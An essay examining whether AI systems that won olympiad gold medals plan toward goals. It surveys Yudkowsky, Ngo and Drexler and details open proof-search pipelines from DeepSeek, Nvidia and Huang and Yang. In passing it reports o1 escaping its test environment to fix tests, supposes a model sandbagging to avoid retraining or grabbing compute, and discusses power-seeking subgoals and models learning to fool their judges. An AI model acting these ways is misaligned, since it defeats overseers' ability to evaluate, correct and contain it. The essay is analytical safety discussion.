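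Yudkowsky was also more worried about science than about theorem proving. Ngo guessed that this was because people have to read and judge scientific results, whereas a machine can check a formal proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor, but added that science involves forming hypotheses about the real world. On many interpretations it also involves devising experiments, which means searching for arrangements that will have particular consequences. But he said the human way of doing mathematics may already involve inferring hidden causes from observations, in which case training in mathematics might yield the ability to do science.

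Google DeepMind's 2024 system, which used formal proofs and explicit search, was fairly close to the prover that Yudkowsky was willing to exempt. The 2025 models were further from it because they wrote prose and were developed from general-purpose language models, which had learned from text about people and the world as well as mathematics. His comments on narrow provers are therefore less reassuring about the 2025 systems than about the 2024 one.

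### The argument applied to the 2025 olympiad

The chat and Soares's essay predate July 2025, so applying them to the gold medals is an inference. In early 2022, Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 above 16%, while Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, put it below 8%. But Christiano said that losing would teach him about the speed of AI progress. The closest remark about goals came from a commenter on OpenAI's announcement, who had expected the result and conceded only that the longer proofs "may require some agency".

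The 2025 problems were hard enough that steps chosen without regard to where they led would almost never have produced a proof. In the 2024 system, a search program chose among the steps. If no such program did so in 2025, the obvious candidate is the model itself. On this view, the 2025 systems still had a planner because training had built one into the model. Given what Yudkowsky says about the cat, this planner shouldn't be assumed to be a distinct component, and some of the selection probably took place in the parallel procedures that neither company has described.

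On this view, it makes little difference that the models only wrote text. A speaker in the dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* says that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people wrongly locate it in an AI that decides and acts. It would therefore arise even with an oracle, a system that only outputs plans. Yudkowsky made the same point when Ngo described a planner that works out how to reach a given goal in a hypothetical situation. He agreed that such a planner might be somewhat safer, but said that anyone could make it dangerous by feeding it the real situation, without changing anything inside it. When Soares noted that some listeners would protest that describing a plan is different from carrying it out, Yudkowsky agreed but said that one line of code would connect the two.

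This reply is stronger for a general reasoning model than for a formal prover, which accepts only formal statements. A reasoning model accepts any request in ordinary language, and by Tworek's account, OpenAI's olympiad model came from the same reinforcement learning system as ChatGPT agent. OpenAI therefore had a method that produced both proofs and actions, as the car comparison would predict. But it had trained for both, so this isn't evidence that practice on proofs alone leads to skill at acting.

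People who hold this view could also point to test-time compute. In 2021 Yudkowsky said one reason dangerous AI would not look exactly like GPT-3 was that nobody could run GPT-3 at a greater search depth, as they could with MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. He expected dangerous systems to have a dial that could be turned up to make them more capable. Test-time compute is something like this dial for reasoning models, and OpenAI's team said that turning it up near the end of the project brought surprising gains.

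The results fit less well with another of Yudkowsky's expectations. He suspected that ordinary training on large transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, would not produce the deep and coherent problem-solving he had in mind, though he said he could be wrong. Soares wrote at the time that shallow pattern-matching had already gone further than he expected, but he still predicted a shift to systems with coherent plans and thought the serious dangers would come after it. Yudkowsky and Soares could now argue that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought has begun that shift, which would make the olympiad models an early example of what worries them. Alternatively, shallow patterns and a lot of computation may have been enough for olympiad mathematics, much as Yudkowsky imagined for the abc conjecture. In that case, five solved problems are little evidence about whether anything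 harder requires deeper planning.

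## The views that the results show skill without goals, or say little about goals

Some people doubt the consequentialism claim because they think a system can be superb at mathematics while having no aims beyond the problem it is solving, and to them the 2025 medals look like an example. Others doubt it because they think outsiders know too little about the 2025 systems to say anything about their goals. If the second group is right, the medals don't support the first group's view either.

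### Proving theorems as a task with an end

When Ngo and Yudkowsky debated theorem provers in 2021, Ngo imagined an AI that learned by having one part set problems and another part solve them. He expected that it could become far better than people at proving theorems without having goals about the real world.

Ngo based his view on how humans came to have goals. Our ancestors spent their days surviving, not solving mathematics problems. Genes also carry very little of what parents know, so every child has to learn about the world from scratch, which Ngo thought had made humans more agentic. Yudkowsky accepted both points. Ngo concluded that emotions and reward signals left by evolution drive human goal-seeking, and that a mind without them would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. He thought mathematics depends far more on pattern recognition than running a company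 does, because a chief executive needs motivation, long-term memory and coherence over long periods.

His main evidence was GPT-3, which could do various reasoning tasks while showing little agency. He also said he would be significantly less optimistic if developers could not get language models to reason without first training them on tasks in complex reinforcement learning environments.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, reaches a similar position by treating AI systems as providers of services. His favourite example is machine translation. Knowing about sport, chemistry and human motives helps a translation system, but its only goal is to translate the sentence it has received, and a more intelligent system would have the same goal. Drexler groups theorem provers with translators, as systems that are neither agents nor "situated", meaning placed in a world on which they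 act.

A third version of the argument starts from how language models learn, which is mostly by predicting the next piece of a text, whatever the text is. Some writers therefore call such a model a simulator and compare it to the laws of physics, which govern ambitious politicians but have no ambitions themselves. The philosopher David Chalmers compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents. On this view, a model writes "it suffices to show" because proofs contain such phrases, and the purpose they express belongs to the kind of text rather than to the model.

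That is a good reason not to infer goals from the wording of a proof, but it explains less about how the model found the proof. The 2025 problems were new, so a model could continue the text correctly only by producing an argument that nobody had written down for it. Predicting that argument may take the same work as discovering it.

*Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* also argues that pure prediction can give a model some push toward influencing the world. Suppose ChatGPT finds a very good way to explain a formula. Many people repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, the next model trains on those, and training strengthens whatever computation produced the explanation. Over many rounds, this favours computations that change what people write. The mechanism is plausible but slow, and it has little bearing on what a model does during one exam.

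### Planning within a task and aims that outlast it

Ngo and Drexler can allow that a prover plans in a modest sense. It proves a lemma because the theorem needs it, and drops an approach that isn't working. A system can do this without trying to bring about anything after the proof is finished. An aim that outlasts the task would show up as behaviour that helps achieve it only later. For example, a model might hand in a deliberately weak answer to avoid retraining, or use the session to obtain more computers for future ones. Systems with and without such an aim both want something in Soares's behaviourist sense, but only a system with one has a reason to care what people do with it after the exam.

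Drexler explains why the difference matters for risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that agents with many different final goals would find the same subgoals useful. They would try to preserve themselves, keep their goals intact, become more intelligent, improve their technology and acquire resources. Drexler points out that these subgoals are useful only when the final goal has indefinite scope and duration. A system whose job ends when it delivers a proof gains nothing from surviving afterwards, and developers who penalise wasted effort would tend to train out any effort it spent on survival. Bostrom also argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Drexler uses this to argue against the usual picture of a power-seeking AI, because if it is true, a very intelligent system can have a short-term goal.

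A narrow goal isn't enough by itself. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarking in about 1990 that a machine whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by converting everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. "Prove this theorem" has the same problem if nothing limits what the system may use. So Drexler asks for goals bounded in space, time and scope, and for training that penalizes resource use and side effects.

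The olympiad's time limit and OpenAI's ban on tools nearly supplied those bounds. But people imposed these limits, and the model's good behaviour within them is weak evidence of what it would do without them. OpenAI's o1 was also working on a bounded task when it got out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

Drexler also rejects the idea that a system trained with rewards must be seeking rewards. The training program uses the reward as a signal for adjusting the model, and the resulting model needn't represent it. He cites DeepMind's work on agents that learn many Atari games, where the researchers could not just add up scores from different games and had to keep rescaling them so that they stayed useful for learning. Such rescaling would be odd if the agent valued the scores for their own sake.

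So OpenAI and Google's use of reinforcement learning doesn't show that their models wanted high marks. This doesn't refute Soares's argument, which requires a trained system to have some target, but not necessarily the one its training rewarded.

### Whether the planner moved into the model

Ngo's best answer to the obvious objection, that the 2025 models planned internally, is an example about poetry. Someone who writes a poem line by line may plan only a few words ahead and consider only a couple of options at each point, yet the finished poem can be highly polished. Ngo doubted that this was a central case of planning. A model might write a proof in the same way, if training on enough proofs gave it such good judgement about the next step that it never needed to represent the whole route.

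Yudkowsky replied that planning is only one way to succeed at search and that the danger comes from strong search, however it works, so he doesn't consider the poem a counterexample. But this makes his position hard to test with proofs, because on his view a long, coherent argument counts as the product of search whatever happened inside the model. It remains an open question whether a strong search for proofs brings other abilities with it.

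Ngo thought the relevant abilities could come in small amounts. He imagined an agent that had learned to do scientific experiments lasting hours or days. It would be very good at extracting patterns from the data, but it would forget what it was doing after a week or a month, because its training had never required long-term memory. Yudkowsky answered with the example of Transformer-XL, a language model. As he remembered it, the model had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (pieces of words) and then worked on stretches of about 4,000. Since that was already about ten times longer, he wouldn't be surprised by a hundred times longer, though Ngo would be a little surprised.

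A week of continuous work is also roughly two orders of magnitude longer than an olympiad problem. The comparison is loose because memory length and planning differ, but it suggests that the length of a task in training may only weakly limit what the model can do afterwards.

In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo objected more broadly that Yudkowsky's early writing about self-improving AI had relied too much on one very powerful abstraction and paid too little attention to how such abstractions get messier when applied to the real world. He suspected Yudkowsky of a related mistake about consequentialism.

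The case for skill without goals is weakest where the 2025 models differ from the ones its supporters had in mind. Ngo was thinking of GPT-3, which was not trained with long reinforcement learning on hard problems. His warning sign has only partly appeared, because language models could already do some reasoning before developers added that training. Drexler has since made a similar point: language models acquired broad knowledge of the world without having to act in it, and further training on particular tasks seems less hazardous than learning everything through action. But OpenAI also used its reinforcement learning system to produce ChatGPT agent, which takes actions.

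Drexler's 2019 argument relied on specialisation too. He expected the pressure for efficiency to remove abilities that a task doesn't need, just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers, so a good translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle. One general-purpose language model can now attempt both tasks. Drexler has acknowledged that he had pictured specialised systems, and that language models suggest general agents may be easier to reach than he had thought. In his view, these models show that intelligence can emerge without goals, but they can also readily take on the role of a system with goals, depending on the prompt.

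This concession matters because, if a prompt can supply a lasting aim, the task ended with the answer only because of how people used the model in July 2025, and someone could use the same model differently. Drexler never claimed that bounded tasks make the technology safe no matter who uses it. In 2019 he described a system driven by reinforcement learning, with access to the internet and the objective of moving money into certain accounts. Such a system might manipulate the news or crash a power grid to profit from a bet on falling prices.

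### Reasons to infer little from the medals

Gary Marcus saw a paradox in the reaction to OpenAI's result. The new model had scored only slightly better than DeepMind's 2024 system, and people were impressed because they assumed it was far more general, but nobody outside the company had seen direct evidence of that. His objection also affects what the result shows about goals, because the argument that skill at proofs carries over to action in the world depends on that skill being general.

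When the methods are undisclosed, readers can't tell from a published solution whether the model usually succeeds or a judge picked out its one good attempt in a hundred. They also can't tell from the solution alone whether the model worked out its approach or adapted one from a similar problem in its training data.

The inference that planning moved inside the model holds only if nothing else outside the model could have replaced the 2024 search program. In a multi-agent system like the one Brown mentioned, engineers could have written a few ordinary instructions that set which attempts to continue, compare or throw away.

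Contest problems also don't test much of what planning is for. The organisers choose problems that a well-prepared student can solve in an afternoon, so contestants know in advance that a solution of manageable length exists. They don't have to decide whether a conjecture is worth a year of work or notice months later that it is false. The mathematician Daniel Litt noted that contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem, while high-quality research takes months or years. One of his own recent papers solved a problem he had been thinking about since 2017. He listed long-term planning among the likely obstacles to autonomous AI research, along with consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. If he was right, the olympiad hardly tested the ability that the consequentialism claim is about.

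Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has an IMO gold medal, said that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate he was in no position to help the research mathematicians there. He thought it entirely unclear whether machines would progress from school techniques to modern research. He was commenting on the medals in July 2025, and later systems are a better test of how far AI can go in research.

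Greg Burnham, who had published his expectations before the contest, doubted that the solutions needed much creativity. He noted that over 15% of the contestants solved problem 3, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years. Language models could already solve hard AIME problems by grinding, which means carrying out many routine steps without a clever idea, and he thought that grinding out olympiad proofs would be new but less exciting. Grinding is close to what Yudkowsky meant by a shallow system.

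These are strong reasons for caution about two particular systems, but they don't show that the question has no answer. Other researchers can build systems with published methods, reach similar scores and examine the models directly. A few facts about the 2025 runs are also public, and the comments that OpenAI's model wrote on its own progress don't fit well with mere recitation. We can conclude that a student planned a proof without reading the student's mind, because we know a good deal about how people do mathematics. We lack that background knowledge about the models, but researchers can acquire it.

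Ignorance isn't evidence of safety either. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that people with a vague picture of the problem can always suppose that, for all they know, some safe approach exists. He preferred to ask what they could conclude from what they did know. Not knowing how OpenAI's model chose its proofs is no more reason to think it had no goals than to think it had them.

### Points in dispute

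Four factual questions separate these positions.

1. **Does a program outside the model direct the search?** If engineers wrote a procedure that decided which attempts to pursue, the 2025 systems were closer to the 2024 one than they looked. Yudkowsky worried less about provers of that kind, so this answer would make the medals less alarming even on his own view.

2. **Does the model search within its own reasoning?** Internalised search means trying, judging and abandoning options in the chain of thought or in the network's activations. Evidence of it would count against the idea that good local judgement is enough. Its absence would trouble Yudkowsky less, given what he says about the cat.

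3. **How far does the ability generalise?** In the 2021 exchange, Ngo and Yudkowsky roughly agreed on a test for shallow understanding, which is to give the system an example slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. Yudkowsky wanted to say that a model might learn to compute 27 × 18 without being able to find the area of a rectangle measuring 27 metres by 18, but he admitted that Codex, then a new programming model from OpenAI, had shown the two to be close together. For olympiad models, the comparable tests are other kinds of hard problem and then tasks that involve acting.

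4. **Does judging one's own proofs bring goals closer?** Lean keeps the standard of success outside the model. A model that judges its own work has to hold some standard itself and keep going until a text meets it. Ngo had listed metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, among the things a chief executive needs more than a mathematician does, and self-judgement narrows that gap. Drexler could answer that the standard applies to one text and lapses when the text is done. But if a fallible model judge scored the training, the model may have learned to convince the judge. Ngo predicted that Yudkowsky would raise this about planners, which might learn to write plans that get good feedback instead of good plans. Yudkowsky's version was that a system which selects plans because people will approve them is already choosing by consequences. A formal verifier leaves much less room for that.

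## How openly published systems reach gold without a formal verifier

Since July 2025, researchers have described three systems that write proofs in natural language, giving enough detail for outsiders to follow most of the steps. A pair of researchers wrote careful prompts for commercially available models, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model both to write proofs and to criticise them, and Nvidia combined three versions of a single model. Each system runs a generate-verify-refine loop, in which models write proofs, criticise them and rewrite them until one passes. An ordinary program decides how many proofs to request, which ones to send back and when to stop.

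### Public models with selection but no rewriting

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline for these loops by testing public models on the 2025 IMO problems, where Gemini 2.5 Pro missed bronze. Each model wrote 32 proofs of a problem, then chose one by judging them in a knockout tournament. Two human judges marked the winning proof without knowing which model had written it. The team repeated this four times per problem, so each score is an average over four winners from 128 attempts.

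Gemini scored 13.3 points out of 42, the best result among the models released before the contest. GPT-5, released later, scored 16.0, three points short of bronze. OpenAI's o3 scored 7.0, its smaller o4-mini 6.0, xAI's Grok 4 5.0 and DeepSeek's R1 2.9. No model scored any points on problem 6, and none averaged more than 0.3 out of 7 on problem 2. But GPT-5 averaged 6.8 on problem 5, and Epoch AI notes that Gemini fully solved problem 3 in at least one of its four tries.

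Even these scores depended heavily on selection. One judge looked through some of the raw proofs and guessed that without the tournament the scores would have fallen below 10%, or about four points. This is one person's impression of a sample, but it agrees with others' findings on first drafts. The judge also noticed that some rejected proofs read more coherently than the winners but contained more factual errors, so the models weren't simply picking the most fluent text.

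A tournament can only select from existing proofs, so if all 32 attempts have a gap, the winner does too. MathArena's procedure did not let the model repair the winning proof.

### Huang and Yang's loop

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, gave the model that chance. Their procedure uses one model in several roles, with web search, code and all other tools switched off:

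1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions value rigour above reaching an answer, and tell it to present only partial results it can prove if it can't finish.
2. The model reviews its solution and tries to improve it.
3. The model receives new instructions to act as a strict IMO marker and not to fix anything. It checks the solution line by line and writes a "bug report", which separates critical errors from justification gaps. A critical error breaks the argument. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a full reason.
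4. Optionally, the model reviews the bug report and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model rewrites the solution using the report, and the procedure returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts a solution only if it passes the check five times out of five. It rejects a solution if critical errors or major gaps keep turning up.

Step 2 is a second request, which gives the model a fresh allowance of thinking tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 of these per request, and proving even a trivial fact can take a few thousand. Huang and Yang saw the model use nearly the whole allowance on its first draft, which was usually poor. They report that the drafts improved noticeably in step 2, before any marker had seen them. Some of the loop's benefit may therefore come from extra room to think and not from criticism. They ran no experiment that separates the two.

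The procedure produced proofs of problems 1 to 5 whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5, and Huang and Yang printed the proofs in full. All three models failed on problem 6, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover a large grid while leaving exactly one square bare in each row and column. Gemini answered 4048, which Epoch AI calls the naive guess. Its argument falsely assumed that every tile lies wholly to the left or wholly to the right of the bare squares.

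In their first experiments, Huang and Yang told Gemini to try induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. When they later removed only these hints, they still obtained proofs of both problems, but with more computation. This supports their view that the hints saved computation without giving the model a new ability.

Huang and Yang don't report how often the loop works, only that they ran it "some number of times" to get a correct solution. If one run in two succeeds, the model is close to solving the problem reliably, but if one in two hundred does, the result depends mostly on the five-pass rule picking out a rare success. Their comparison with MathArena's baseline of about 32% for Gemini is also uneven, because MathArena fixed its budget in advance and averaged over four runs, whereas they report one accepted proof per problem after an unstated number of runs. They report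 no outside marking of their IMO proofs, and Epoch AI pointed out in August 2025 that nobody had preregistered or independently verified the result.

Others have since tested the loop independently, with mixed results. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students held after the code came out. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena team, reports that the team's own experts wrote the marking schemes and marked the solutions to the ten problems. The loop scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 contestants. Gemini on its own scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd.

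Huang and Yang's loop helped much less on harder problems when Google DeepMind tested it. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had experts mark several systems on two sets of 30 proof problems. The loop raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 55.2% to 69.5% on the easier set, and from 17.6% to 24.8% on the advanced set, which imitates complete IMO papers. Google's gold-medal version of Deep Think scored 65.7% on the advanced set. IMO medallists wrote 18 of the advanced problems, and the loop gained less than two percentage points on those. Google may have allowed the loop fewer attempts than Huang and Yang did, but the pattern suggests that rewriting helps most when the model can already nearly solve the problem. This fits Epoch AI's view that the five problems solved in 2025 were easy to medium by olympiad standards.

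Better models improve the results. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports that a procedure using off-the-shelf Gemini models has since beaten the gold-medal Deep Think on the advanced set, though an automatic grader produced most of the paper's scores.

### DeepSeek's pool of proofs

DeepSeek's system works on many solutions at once, whereas Huang and Yang's loop improves one at a time. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that DeepSeek trained both to write proofs and to criticise them. For each problem, the model first writes 64 proofs. It then writes 64 separate analyses of each proof, and each analysis ends in a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

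If no proof has passed, the program takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring analyses that found a fault because the others give the model nothing to repair. The model writes a new version of the proof for each pair, adding up to 512 proofs to the pool each round. The loop stops when a proof gets a perfect score in all 64 analyses, or after 16 rounds. A problem that used every round could therefore need over 8,000 proofs and, if each received all 64 analyses, about half a million analyses in total.

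Running many analyses guards against errors that a critic sometimes misses. Suppose the model detects a particular mistake in one reading out of five. The chance that five independent readings all miss it is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about a third. The chance that 64 all miss it is less than one in a million. More readings don't help if the model can never detect the mistake.

Mathematical experts then assessed the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved problems 1 to 5 of the 2025 IMO for 35 points, the same score as OpenAI and Google. It also solved four of six problems from the 2024 Chinese olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. All these problems were public before DeepSeek released the model, and DeepSeek had trained it on olympiad problems from a popular web forum, so this is a weaker test than a live contest.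 DeepSeek's experts found the system better than Google's gold-medal Deep Think on the easier of Google's two problem sets and competitive with it on the advanced one.

Shao and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the effect of rewriting proofs from the effect of selecting among them. They took the 31 problems on the shortlist for the 2024 IMO and started 32 independent attempts at each. In every attempt the model wrote a proof, assessed it, and rewrote it until it gave itself full marks or had written eight versions. No program chose between rival proofs within an attempt. The average quality of the final proofs rose substantially as the researchers allowed more versions. Choosing the proof the model had marked highest out of the 32 for each problem raised quality much further. DeepSeek's own verifier scored the quality of these proofs, so this is weaker evidence than the expert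 marks.

Their explanation for the gain matches what Huang and Yang saw in Gemini. The model can write at most about 128,000 tokens per request. On hard problems it often detects that its proof is invalid but has too few tokens left to fix it, and a new request gives it more.

### Nvidia's three versions of one model

Nvidia's system is the only one of the three with an official IMO mark. According to Moshkov and colleagues, it uses three checkpoints (saved versions) of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The first is the released model. Nvidia fine-tuned the second on proofs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a more recent DeepSeek model, and trained the third with reinforcement learning on proof problems, using rewards modelled on DeepSeek's.

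The first round produces 384 candidate proofs for each problem. Nvidia wrote eight sets of instructions, which tell the model, for example, to prove small lemmas first, compare several routes, or look for counterexamples. Each version of the model writes 16 proofs under each set. The fine-tuned and reinforcement-learned versions then each judge every proof eight times. The program accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements give it full marks.

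If no proof passes, the program picks up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs and sends each one, with up to eight critiques, to all three versions. Each version writes four new attempts from each proof, for up to 192 per round. The new proofs join the pool. The search runs for at most eight rounds, counting the first. Once a version has produced an accepted proof, it stops writing, but the others finish the round, so the search can end with up to three finalists.

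A separate stage then chooses the submission. The three versions together give each finalist 48 scores on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7. Their instructions are now to give a mark, whereas the earlier ones were to give useful criticism. The program submits the proof with the highest average score, or the shorter proof in a tie. If no proof ever passed, it submits the highest-ranked one in the pool.

At the 2026 contest, the system earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the two hard ones, 3 and 6. Its total of 30 was one point above the gold cutoff. The run used 2.31 billion tokens, although all six submitted proofs had appeared within the first 707 million. Problems 1 and 2 both earned seven points, but problem 1 took 5.6 million tokens and problem 2 took 227 million.

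The proofs of problems 1, 4 and 5 came from the first round. Only problem 2 needed rewriting to get full marks, and one round was enough. That round probably decided the medal, because an unrefined proof of problem 2 would have needed at least six points to keep the total at 29. Further search on problems 3 and 6 achieved nothing in the remaining hours. Nvidia let the search continue after the deadline, and after nearly eight and a half hours it found a better attempt at problem 6. Independent mathematicians unofficially gave that attempt four points.

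| | Huang and Yang | Shao and colleagues (DeepSeek) | Moshkov and colleagues (Nvidia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proofs per problem | One per run; number of runs not given | 64 | 384 |
| Rewriting | One solution, revised repeatedly | Up to 16 rounds, up to 512 proofs each | Up to 7 rounds after the first, up to 192 proofs each |
| Acceptance rule | Passes 5 checks out of 5 | Passes 64 out of 64 | Passes 16 out of 16 |
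| If nothing passes | Rejects the solution | Takes the highest-scoring proof | Submits the highest-ranked proof |
| Problems fully solved | 2025: 1 to 5 | 2025: 1 to 5 | 2026: 1, 2, 4 and 5 |
| Who marked the proofs | No outside marking reported | Experts, for DeepSeek | Official IMO graders |

### How much the rewriting adds

Nvidia also measured parts of its system separately on 30 development problems, 20 new and 10 from recent contests, worth 210 points in total. Three models from other companies assigned the scores in the table. In the first seven rows, a problem scores zero unless the system's own judges accept a proof of it, and the number of accepted problems is in brackets. The final row also gives credit for the best remaining proof of each problem without an accepted one.

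| After round | Released model | Reinforcement-learned version | Fine-tuned version | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 (5) | 47 (7) | 70 (10) | 91 (13) |
| 2 | 72 (12) | 82 (12) | 98 (14) | 160 (23) |
| 3 | 93 (15) | 109 (16) | 112 (16) | 167 (24) |
| 4 | 114 (18) | 137 (20) | 126 (18) | 167 (24) |
| 5 | 128 (20) | 137 (20) | 140 (20) | 167 (24) |
| 6 | 142 (22) | 151 (22) | 147 (21) | 167 (25) |
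| 8 | 145 (23) | 152 (23) | 147 (21) | 167 (25) |
| 8, plus best unaccepted proofs | 162 | 180 | 165 | 188 |

On the 30 test problems, rewriting raised the released model's score from 34 to 145 and nearly doubled the combined score of the three versions. The choice of problems exaggerates these gains. Nvidia selected them with the help of an earlier run of the released model and deliberately included ten that this model had first solved between rounds 3 and 8, so the test was bound to show a benefit from rewriting, at least for that model.

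The other feature is the rule that an unaccepted proof scores zero. A correct proof that fails to convince one judge in 16 counts for nothing in round 1. When a tidier version passes in round 2, all seven points look like a gain from rewriting. Nvidia's other measurements allow a rough correction. When the jury scored the combined system's top-ranked proof of every problem, accepted or not, its 384 attempts earned 158 points after the first round and 188 after eight. The ranking rules differed slightly, but on this reading rewriting added about 30 points out of 210, not the 76 that the accepted-only rows suggest, and much of the apparent gain came from producing proofs the system would accept.

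That is still a real gain, and the combined system reached its final accepted-only score by round 3. It accepted one more proof in round 6, but the jury gave that proof no points.

### Why more attempts add less than a second model

Nvidia then asked whether it is better to take more first-round attempts from one version or to use the same computation on another. In the table, a proof counts as accepted if the version trained with reinforcement learning gives it full marks all eight times. This rule is less strict than the contest system's, so more proofs pass.

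| First-round attempts per problem | Tokens (billions) | Problems with an accepted proof | Jury score, best proof of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learned version, 128 | 0.76 | 13 | 135 |
| Reinforcement-learned version, 256 | 1.59 | 14 | 139 |
| Reinforcement-learned 128 + fine-tuned 64 | 1.55 | 15 | 159 |
| Reinforcement-learned 128 + fine-tuned 128 | 2.36 | 18 | 159 |
| Reinforcement-learned 128 + released model 128 | 1.06 | 13 | 140 |
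| All three, 128 each | 2.67 | 18 | 158 |

Doubling the attempts of one version added a single accepted problem, which is unsurprising. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At *p* = 1/10, success within 128 attempts is already almost certain. At *p* = 1/10,000, doubling to 256 attempts raises the chance only from about 1.3% to 2.5%. Doubling makes a large difference only in a narrow range between these values, such as at *p* = 1/128, where the chance rises from 63% to 87%. Nvidia's result suggests that few of the 30 problems lay in that range and that most were either within the version's reach or far outside it.

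Differently trained versions of a model can solve different problems. Of the 18 problems that the reinforcement-learned and fine-tuned versions solved between them, both solved six, only the reinforcement-learned version solved seven, and only the fine-tuned version solved five. Doubling the reinforcement-learned version's attempts let it solve just one of those five. Adding 64 attempts by the fine-tuned version raised the jury score by 24 points, while the extra 128 attempts by the reinforcement-learned version used about as many tokens and raised it by four.

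But the released model, also a separate version, added no accepted problems. The other two descend from it, so it may have had no strengths they lacked. The fine-tuned version learned from proofs by another company's model, which plausibly explains its different strengths, though Nvidia didn't test this.

Moshkov and colleagues also tried to improve the program outside the model, with little success. In one experiment, the program summarised the lessons of all previous attempts and passed the summary to every rewrite. After ten rounds on 51 difficult problems, this version had solved 42, compared with 44 for the plain version. In another, the model received four dissimilar proofs with instructions to combine their useful parts. This method and rewriting a single proof each solved 22 of 47 problems, 21 of which were the same.

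A third experiment tested whether the program could save computation by dropping weak candidates early. It made three quick judgements of each first-round proof and kept only the best 32. Nvidia found that, in 44% of the problems the standard system had solved only after rewriting, this filter would have discarded the first-round proof that led to the accepted one. Human experts read 14 of these accepted proofs and found 13 fully correct; the other was for a problem with a faulty statement. Drafts that looked poor in round 1 often led to correct proofs, so the program did better by keeping them than by trying to predict which ones would.

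### What this says about the closed systems of 2025

These systems show that a language model run in a loop by ordinary software, with no formal verifier, is enough for olympiad gold, but they don't show that OpenAI or Google used such a loop. On the 2025 problems, Huang and Yang repeatedly revised one solution while DeepSeek used a pool of thousands of solutions, so a score of 35 doesn't identify the procedure behind it. The similarity among the open systems is also weak evidence of what OpenAI and Google did, because the open systems weren't developed independently. Nvidia modelled its search on DeepSeek's, and Shao and colleagues cite Google's medal as showing that a language model can verify complex proofs.

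Some evidence suggests that Google had more than a loop. On the advanced problems that its experts marked, Huang and Yang's procedure around the public Gemini 2.5 Pro got 24.8%, the Deep Think that Google sold to subscribers got 37.6%, and the gold-medal version got 65.7%. Better training, much more computation or a different procedure could each account for the difference. Luong and colleagues also report, though Google's announcement did not, that the company compared many internal models on these problems as part of its IMO effort, using marks from human experts. Google later published a thousand of those marks. So people judged proofs by many candidate models at some stage of the effort, even if a model did the judging during the exam.

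The features that OpenAI and Google disclosed fit more than one design. OpenAI's model returned "no answer" on problem 6. Huang and Yang's program can produce that outcome by rejecting every solution. DeepSeek's model usually pointed out the real flaws in its own failed proofs, so a model can also conclude in its own text that it has no answer. Nvidia's program would have submitted its best attempt regardless. Google said that combining several solutions was central to Deep Think, yet Nvidia gained nothing from asking its model to merge four proofs. Perhaps Google trained its model to combine ideas, which Nvidia doesn't report doing, or perhaps the merging mattered less than Google's announcement implied.

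## Whether sampling many proofs and choosing one is search

The 2024 system searched with a program that engineers had written. The open systems of 2025 and 2026 also run a program around a language model, which has the model write many proofs and then keeps one. If that is search too, the open systems replaced the search program with a simpler one. This affects the debate about planning, because AI researchers use the words "search" and "planning" together. The study notes *Solving Problems by Searching* define search as what an agent does when it has to plan ahead by considering sequences of actions that lead to a goal.

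### What counts as search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, defined problem solving broadly in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). In their definition, stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. One of their examples is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A program could guess numbers and try them. A better generator subtracts CX from both sides, then B, then divides. Each step modifies the previous expression and brings it closer to the form "X = something". They counted this as search even though the program makes no errors and its tree of possibilities has only one branch.

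David Poole and Alan Mackworth describe a narrower kind of search in the textbook chapter *Searching for Solutions*. Their program keeps a collection of partial paths, called the frontier. It repeatedly removes one path, checks whether that path reaches the goal and, if not, adds every path that extends it by one step. How the program chooses the next path defines the search strategy.

For problems too big for this, *Local Search*, from the same textbook, describes a program that starts with a complete candidate, such as a full delivery schedule that breaks some of the rules. The program changes the schedule a little at a time to remove the violations and can start again from a new schedule if it gets stuck.

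These accounts suggest a working definition in which a search has candidates, a way to generate more, a way to evaluate them, a rule that uses the evaluations to decide what to pursue next, and a stopping rule. The table applies this definition to the program outside the model.

| Procedure | Candidates | How new ones arise | Evaluation | What to pursue next | Stopping rule | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
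| One chain of thought | One answer | The model continues its text | None outside the text | No outside rule | The model finishes or runs out of tokens | Not in the outer program |
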